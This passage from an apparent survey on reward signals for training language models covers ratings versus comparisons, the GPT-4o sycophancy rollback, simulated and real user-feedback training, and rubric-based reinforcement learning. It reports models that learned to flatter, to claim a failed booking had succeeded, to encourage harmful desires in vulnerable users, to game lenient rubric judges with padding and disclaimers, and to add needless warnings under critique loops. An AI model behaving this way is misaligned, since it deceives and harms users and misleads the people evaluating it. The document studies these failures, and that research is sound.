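Human annotators didn't favor longer answers in either format here. Winning and losing answers both averaged 49.5 words in the comparisons, and ratings didn't rise with length. However, Alpaca's answers were limited to 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

### Why each format favors its own model

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people judged the picks against DaVinci003's answers. When people compared the answers, unselected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2%, and the comparison model's picks 45.1%. When people rated each answer separately, the two models raised the win rate by similar amounts, 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for comparisons.

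The table shows the comparison-trained version's lead, in points, in this experiment and three variations. A negative number means the ratings-trained version did better.

| Experiment | Judge | Lead when the judge compares | Lead when the judge rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, Alpaca reward models | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best of 64, smaller RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
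| The same, with ratings converted into pairs | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected answers | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

A reward model trained on comparisons learns to recognize answers that look good next to another answer, and a judge who compares answers applies the same standard. A judge who sees one answer at a time may not notice that advantage. Both reward models in the third row were trained with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so a difference in training objective can't explain the pattern.

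In the last three rows, GPT-3.5 both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have learned GPT-3.5's quirks. In the first row, where people were the judges, the model trained on ratings led when answers were rated separately, but the lead was too small to mean much. There is better evidence that training on comparisons gave an advantage only when people compared answers. A benchmark based on pairwise win rates may therefore favor models trained on comparisons.

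### Which format resists style better?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied three habits: assertiveness, complicated wording and flattery. They took the losing answer from pairs in MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and had a language model rewrite it in one of these styles without changing its content. Four open models then judged the pairs again. They switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

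The separate scores were stable partly because they contained many ties. When two answers were matched in quality, the judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. A judge who gave every answer a 5 would also never be swayed by style, so stability alone doesn't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

The researchers therefore tested whether the judges could still recognize the better answer when one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke at least one. When the style was neutral, the judges usually identified the better answer, whether they compared the two or scored them separately. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but separate scores hardly changed.

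These results suggest that training on separate scores would make models less inclined to bluster or flatter. But Tripathi and colleagues tested only judges and didn't train models on the judges' verdicts. Training on coarse scores could also be slow, since a policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same score.

### Ratings and comparisons in one dataset

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected much cleaner data to compare reward models. For each prompt, annotators saw two answers and rated both on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

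The difference in helpfulness ratings between two answers correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But when the ratings were equal, annotators consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time, so comparisons captured differences too small for the five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of label. They also tried a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that uses the strength of the preference:

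$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a "much better" judgment counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
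| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Models trained on ratings were better than those trained on plain comparisons at separating good chat answers from excellent ones and at judging when a refusal was right, but worse at recognizing correct mathematics and code. Most of the overall gap disappeared once the comparisons included how strongly one answer was preferred, which suggests the missing information mattered more than the format. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format "does not matter too much". Training on both kinds of label worked best, and extrapolating the change between the two training stages raised the score to 94.1, the highest at the time among more than 140 models on the public leaderboard.

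But the annotators saw both answers when they rated them, so these weren't strictly ratings of single answers. The experiment compares two ways of recording a judgment and doesn't test what happens when an annotator sees only one answer.

RewardBench doesn't measure habits either. In the main reinforcement learning runs, which used the combined reward model, average answer length grew from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with one algorithm and 2,200 with another, although annotators had instructions to penalize unnecessary length. Because the reward model was trained on both ratings and comparisons, the growth can't be attributed to either format alone.

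The ratings model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4 and have the same meaning across prompts, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, which are meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users who have no rating guidelines and often have a personal stake in the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened after the company gave these ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o.

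OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

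An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose flattering answers score 0.3 lower than plain ones on the primary reward and 0.4 higher on a thumbs reward. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their combined score is 0.23 lower than that of plain answers. With equal weights, it is 0.05 higher. If 30% of the base policy's answers are flattering, the tilting formula at a pressure of 10 puts the share of flattering answers at 4% with the first weights and 41% with equal weights, although neither reward has changed.

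Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the model. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy because they partly measured the same reactions that training had rewarded.

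The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI admitted in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its fuller account of May 2, the company blamed the combination of changes. It suggested that user feedback probably amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports a test with only the thumbs signal removed, so we can't tell from the incident how much the clicks contributed. Shapira and colleagues consider the incident consistent with their theory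 of sycophancy in pairwise data, although a thumbs click rates only one answer.

OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to include sycophancy tests in its review.

### When the model can tell who is rating

Several months before the incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users, played by other language models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. The experiments covered 28 kinds of situation in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening conversations.

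| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talks | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire and leave out the risks |
| Booking a trip | The impression that all was well | To claim success after the booking tool had failed, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Advice that led to an enjoyable experience | To play down the harm, so that more users took the risk |
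| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model had mostly behaved well before training, but the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% of users didn't prevent this because the tilting formula applies to each prompt separately. If a message reveals that a user is vulnerable, only the rewards for answers to such messages matter.

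A model usually has no information about the hired annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. But it can infer from a user's messages what will please that particular user. This difference would also apply to comparisons if users compared answers in their own conversations.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and none in the 2% case. Mixing in safety data, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to prevent the harm in therapy conversations. Using a judge model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but it backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from making them.

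These results all come from simulated feedback in settings where the researchers expected problems, and they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn from exploitable ratings but leave open how often real users give them.

### Hearts from real users

Meta has since run a similar experiment with real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and counted every message without one as a negative example, although most satisfied users probably never react. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of this reward, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

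| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |

The models became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also tended to end conversations, because users often leave a heart when a conversation ends. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. In extreme cases, the model with the highest weight said goodbye in every turn.

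This is the best evidence here that a particular rating signal leaves a fingerprint, since the training was otherwise identical. The habits also differ from those that comparisons tend to produce, with more warmth and more farewells but no extra length. However, Han and colleagues made sure that their reward model barely responded to length, and training on hearts might lengthen answers without that precaution. The habits also reflect how people use this button, so ratings from one marked "correct" might have produced different results.

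The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. The researchers relied on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to limit the effects of these errors, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary signal.

Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or look for the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides indirect evidence that real users can reward harmful answers. The study used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. About 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the assistant validated what the user already believed. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations that could undermine their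 judgment. The study didn't train a model on these ratings, but a reward model that predicted them could learn to favor such conversations.

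## Do rubric scores produce padded and hedged answers?

An answer's warmth or length can sway a judge's single overall rating without anyone noticing. A rubric should reduce this effect because it splits the judgment into separate criteria that anyone can read. But most criteria describe something a good answer contains, so the easiest way to satisfy more of them is to put more into the answer.

### What an extra sentence earns

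Rubrics can also list faults, which carry negative weights. One version of the reward extends the weighted share of criteria met to cover these faults, with $c_k$ again 1 if criterion $k$ holds for the answer and 0 if not:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, c_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1 - c_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

In one version of rubric scoring, an answer earns points for each desired feature it has and each listed fault it avoids. Another version subtracts the weights of the answer's faults from the weights of its desired features, then divides by the sum of the positive weights. Both rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, except that the second usually turns negative totals into zero, so those answers tie.

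Suppose that a parent writes "My baby has a fever" and the judge uses this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | +5 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | +3 |
| Recommends plenty of fluids | +2 |
| Advises the parent to consult a doctor | +2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −3 |

A two-sentence answer asks how old the baby is and says that a fever before three months needs urgent care. It earns 5 points for the advice and 3 for not recommending aspirin, for a reward of 8/15, or 0.53. Adding a sentence about fluids raises the reward to 0.67, and adding a suggestion to consult a doctor raises it to 0.80. The reward stays at 0.80 if the model also adds a paragraph on the history of the thermometer or the false claim that antibiotics cure every fever, because recommending aspirin is the only bad addition that loses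 points.

GRPO can make a minor criterion count heavily because it divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers score the same except that one earns points for mentioning fluids, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, whether the criterion is worth 2 points or 20. The weights matter only when the answers differ on more than one criterion.

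*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured these incentives on real medical rubrics before any training. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the last two edits had practically no effect. In a related test, correct material that no criterion required scored 22.7 points in medicine and between 10.8 and 18.9 in science, dialogue and writing.

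### When the judge is too lenient

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effects of training a model on such rewards for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from the public collection RubricHub. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' decisions.

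Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel models rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of incorrect credits, by weight, rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Under the weak judge in medicine, the share also rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't prevent the rise.

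The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In about 35% it credited something the answer had implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something related to what the criterion required. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same kind of error in medical tasks and calls credit for absent content "vacuous credit". The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

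Lenient judging also coincided with longer answers. In medicine, average length grew to 4.1 times its starting value under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. In science, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. The runs differed only in the judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once. Late in training, the medical model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its HealthBench gains, while the one trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its own.

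### When the judge is right and the answer is still worse

Training with a stronger judge didn't remove the padding. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the base model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The table shows the panel's average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

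| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The instructions for the judges without rubrics somewhat favored short, accurate answers. These judges were told to rate conciseness among other qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A panel without these instructions might have scored the trained model higher. Still, all three judges found the same pattern, and the average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

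To explain the result, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing a fact, a disclaimer or a stylistic feature, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way it could be wrong, vague or tedious.

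During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across eight checkpoints, answers that met more presence-based criteria than usual for their prompt also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to make more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of their claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01), so the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

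These are correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would train a model on rubrics with a different balance, which they didn't do. Their replication used prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 there, but the balance of those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop, because the model had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics as before.

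### Is the list to blame, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested another explanation, that the trouble comes from adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, changing how the reward combined the criteria but not their wording. They measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. They also measured appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care. Results in the table are averages of three runs.

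| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

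When the scores for each criterion were added up, as is usual, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. In one case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Giving a single score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss in appropriateness with the same criteria. This method also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

Grouping criteria helps because meeting an easy criterion by itself now earns few points. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for correct emergency advice, which the model manages 10% of the time, and 2 points for a reminder about fluids. If the scores are added separately, including the reminder always earns 2 points. If the rubric instead gives all 7 points only if the answer meets both criteria, including the reminder earns an average of 0.7 points. For a model that already includes the reminder, giving correct emergency advice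 then adds 7 points instead of 5.

ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels all of the group's points. The needless high-risk test, which had previously carried no penalty, lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

The experiment provides much better causal evidence than the correlations, at least in medicine, but it doesn't rule out length as a cause. The standard run's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. The length-limited run's were 42% shorter than that, but still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric didn't prevent padding either. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, and their appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's.

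Supervised fine-tuning on RubricHub's demonstrations raised appropriateness to 66.3, and on HealthBench it beat both the standard rubric reward and ProRubric. So the medical prompts weren't the problem, although the result also depends on who wrote the demonstrations. However, the fine-tuned model lost about 5 points on each of two tests of medical and scientific knowledge.

Appropriateness also fell most in medicine, by 28.9 points. It fell by 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science they disagreed almost completely, with one preferring the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. Asking a judge model without a rubric is therefore an unreliable way to judge whether longer answers are worse.

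### Do rubrics make models hedge?

There is less evidence on hedging than on padding, and it depends on what counts as a hedge. Mahmoud and colleagues report figures for disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from before and after training. Criteria that required a disclaimer made up 8.4% of the weight. The base model met 25.6% of them and the trained model met 60.4%, the largest increase for any type of criterion. On HealthBench prompts, the figure rose from 45.4% to 56.2%.

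Disclaimers are an easy way to raise a rubric score because the same sentence can satisfy a criterion on thousands of prompts. But this measurement covers only prompts whose rubrics included a criterion for a disclaimer, and many of those criteria were probably reasonable, so it doesn't show how often the model added disclaimers where nobody wanted them. The panel's safety ratings fell slightly, so the extra disclaimers didn't make the answers look safer.

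A rubric can make a model express more doubt about a claim or less. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a user who wanted a definitive statement on saffron tea for mild depression. The rubric took away 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants, and gave 7 for discussing the clinical trials while preserving uncertainty. The base model made the false comparison, while the model trained on rubrics declined to give a definitive answer and explained how limited the evidence was. A careful doctor would want this hedging, though this is a single case that was picked to illustrate the method's benefits.

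Other rubrics discourage expressions of doubt. In an experiment on sycophancy by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a rubric for "responsiveness" favored answers "without hedging, caveats, or unsolicited corrections", and one for "respect for expertise" called for confident statements. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and refines rubrics, flags criteria that reward phrases such as "I don't know" more than reasonable assumptions. It treats "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" as a bad criterion and suggests instead rewarding answers that state the assumed value and use it consistently.

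Rubric training therefore seems to produce whichever tone the criteria describe. The disclaimer figures support the claim that models learn boilerplate when rubrics reward it. Testing the broader claim that rubric training makes models express needless doubt would require counting unwanted caveats before and after training, and none of these experiments includes such a count.

### Rubrics that favor agreement

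The sycophancy experiment at Meta tested whether well-meant criteria can also teach a model to agree with mistaken users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values seen in real conversations, such as empathy and social harmony, and chose 20 because they were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a rubric stressing each value, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony favored answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each rubric had a counterpart that stressed the opposite.

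The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each of these 40 rubrics and one neutral rubric. They then tested every model on about 3,300 messages designed to elicit sycophancy.

| Training rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value stressed | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Opposite stressed | 36.93% |

The gap of 2.95 points between the first and last rows is small, but it was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, with no sign that it had stopped growing.

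In a second experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. For example, stressing "self-expression" raised it, while stressing "clinical precision" lowered it. So the effect comes from a rubric's guidance on agreement, and using rubrics doesn't in itself make a model sycophantic. These rubrics were also short paragraphs used to give a single score from 1 to 5, so they were closer to rating guidelines than to a weighted checklist.

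### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers can rarely tell which of a judge's biases a model has exploited, because real judges have many. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed, CHERRL, that plants a single known bias. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature. The four features used were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific output format. Because the two scores are kept separate, researchers can see when the total keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls.

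They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on medical prompts from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. For the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they also calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer had it.

| Prompts | Planted preference | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
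| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Output format | Never | – |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | Never | – |

The model found a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the rubric score initially discouraged it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in the two runs without exploitation for the model to discover it in time, and that explanation fits the tilting formula.

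Once exploitation began, the frequency of most of the habits rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the output format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

With an unbiased judge, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a judge biased toward self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. That bias took the longest to exploit and did the most harm. The biases were planted and large, so the experiment can't show how common they are in ordinary judges, but six runs suggest which habits to expect first. Good medical answers often include detail and disclaimers, which may be why padding appears so early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

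### Repairing the rubric

If rubrics reward the presence of content too much, the obvious fix is to add criteria that penalize faults. Gunjal and colleagues recommend such criteria for frequent or high-risk errors. Mahmoud and colleagues propose targeted negative criteria as a next step but didn't test them. ProRubric provides some evidence that such criteria help, since appropriateness was 2.3 points lower without its failure clauses, though this effect was small compared with that of grouping.

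By contrast, *Rubricon* flags negative criteria for removal, because an answer that says nothing satisfies them. In the fever example, an empty answer would score 3/15, or 0.20, for not recommending aspirin. The danger is small when other criteria reward useful content, but a rubric made up mostly of prohibitions would teach a model to say little.

A second approach revises the rubric to block exploits. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is flawed, and a third revises the rubric to catch the flaw. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. Training on them gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

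Other systems keep revising the rubric during training to catch exploits that appear only later. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* warns that this can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift along with the model they are supposed to correct.

The simplest remedy is to keep the criteria unchanged but ignore some of them during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random part of each rubric at every training step, and drops the same part for all answers to a prompt so that their scores stay comparable. On average this only shrinks an answer's lead over the others, but leads that rest on a single criterion vary more. If half the criteria drop out at random, a lead of 6 points from one criterion becomes 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A lead of 6 points from six one-point criteria also averages 3, but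 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Shortcuts that exploit one criterion are therefore rewarded less consistently than broad improvements.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers on other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. In science, every answer late in training reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. The table shows the average scores Claude gave between steps 400 and 600, and the last column shows the best score from the run without dropout.

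| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped | Peak without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline in nearly every case. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the largest medical model slightly worse than no dropout, and a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse still. Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once, so dropping one criterion can leave a copy in place. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50% and improved scores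 at every model size in both subjects.

In all six rows, however, the run without dropout had a higher peak than either dropout run's late average. A developer who stopped training at that peak would have gained more than one who used dropout and kept training. The peak is hard to find because the training judge's score keeps rising after it and, in this study, the stronger judge cost 20 times as much.

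Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the same answers become when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The panel also scored answers much higher when the model wrote them with the rubric in its prompt. Even the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the highest score that the model trained with the weak judge reached without it.

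## Do critiques and written principles make models over-cautious?

A rubric's criteria are usually fixed before anyone sees the answer, but a critic can object to anything the answer contains. A model that has to explain what is wrong with every answer may find fault with good ones too. The easiest fix is often to add a warning or qualification, and a model trained on the revised answers could learn to warn people who don't need it.

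Over-caution can mean adding needless caveats, sounding preachy, or refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). These habits don't always occur together. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analyzed refusals by 16 models and found no hedging, although most of the models took a negative stance in 55 to 91% of their refusals. A study that measures only refusals therefore provides little evidence about caveats.

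### The critique-and-revision loop

Anthropic's researchers introduced the best-known version of the loop in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, illustrate it with a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi:

1. A model trained only to be helpful recommends an app for the job.
2. An instruction asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be against the law.
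3. Another instruction asks for a version without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and mentions possible legal trouble.
4. The researchers pair the new answer with the original question and leave out the critique. The pair can go through the loop again or serve as a demonstration.

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, most of them written to provoke harmful answers. Each round used one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

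The wifi answer had a real fault when it was first critiqued. Another example from the paper shows what can happen when critiques continue after the serious faults are gone. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision condemned theft and suggested food banks and assistance programs. In the second critique, the model called this answer "perfect", but the loop continued. In the third, it asked for stronger discouragement, then added "Please do not commit a crime." In the fourth, it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, then added a line about always treating others ethically and respectfully. The answer grew from 37 words to 51 over the four revisions, but the useful advice hardly changed after the first.

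The instructions encouraged this. Four of the 16 critique instructions ask for the "strongest argument" that the answer was harmful or could be improved. None of the revision instructions asks the model to remove needless warnings or keep the answer short.

False objections could accumulate over repeated rounds of critique. Suppose a critic objects to a faultless answer 40% of the time, and each objection adds a needless warning that later rounds leave in place. After four rounds, $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%, of the answers would contain at least one such warning. Across the revisions from all four rounds, the share would be 67%, and supervised fine-tuning on those revisions would teach the model to add warnings at about that rate. If the loop stopped as soon as the critic approved an answer, only 40% of the final answers would contain a needless warning.

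### Evasive answers and soothing boilerplate

Constitutional AI was meant to make models less evasive. Anthropic's previous assistant, trained on human comparisons, often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowd workers rewarding evasive answers to harmful prompts. The researchers wanted the new assistant to explain its objections instead, and they report that it was "virtually never evasive".

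However, when Bai and colleagues trained the model for too long, it sometimes became overly harsh, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen.

This boilerplate appeared in the second stage of training, which uses comparisons. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the better one according to a randomly selected principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. In one version, the language model that compared answers reasoned step by step before choosing, which resembles a critique, but only its preference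 entered the training data.

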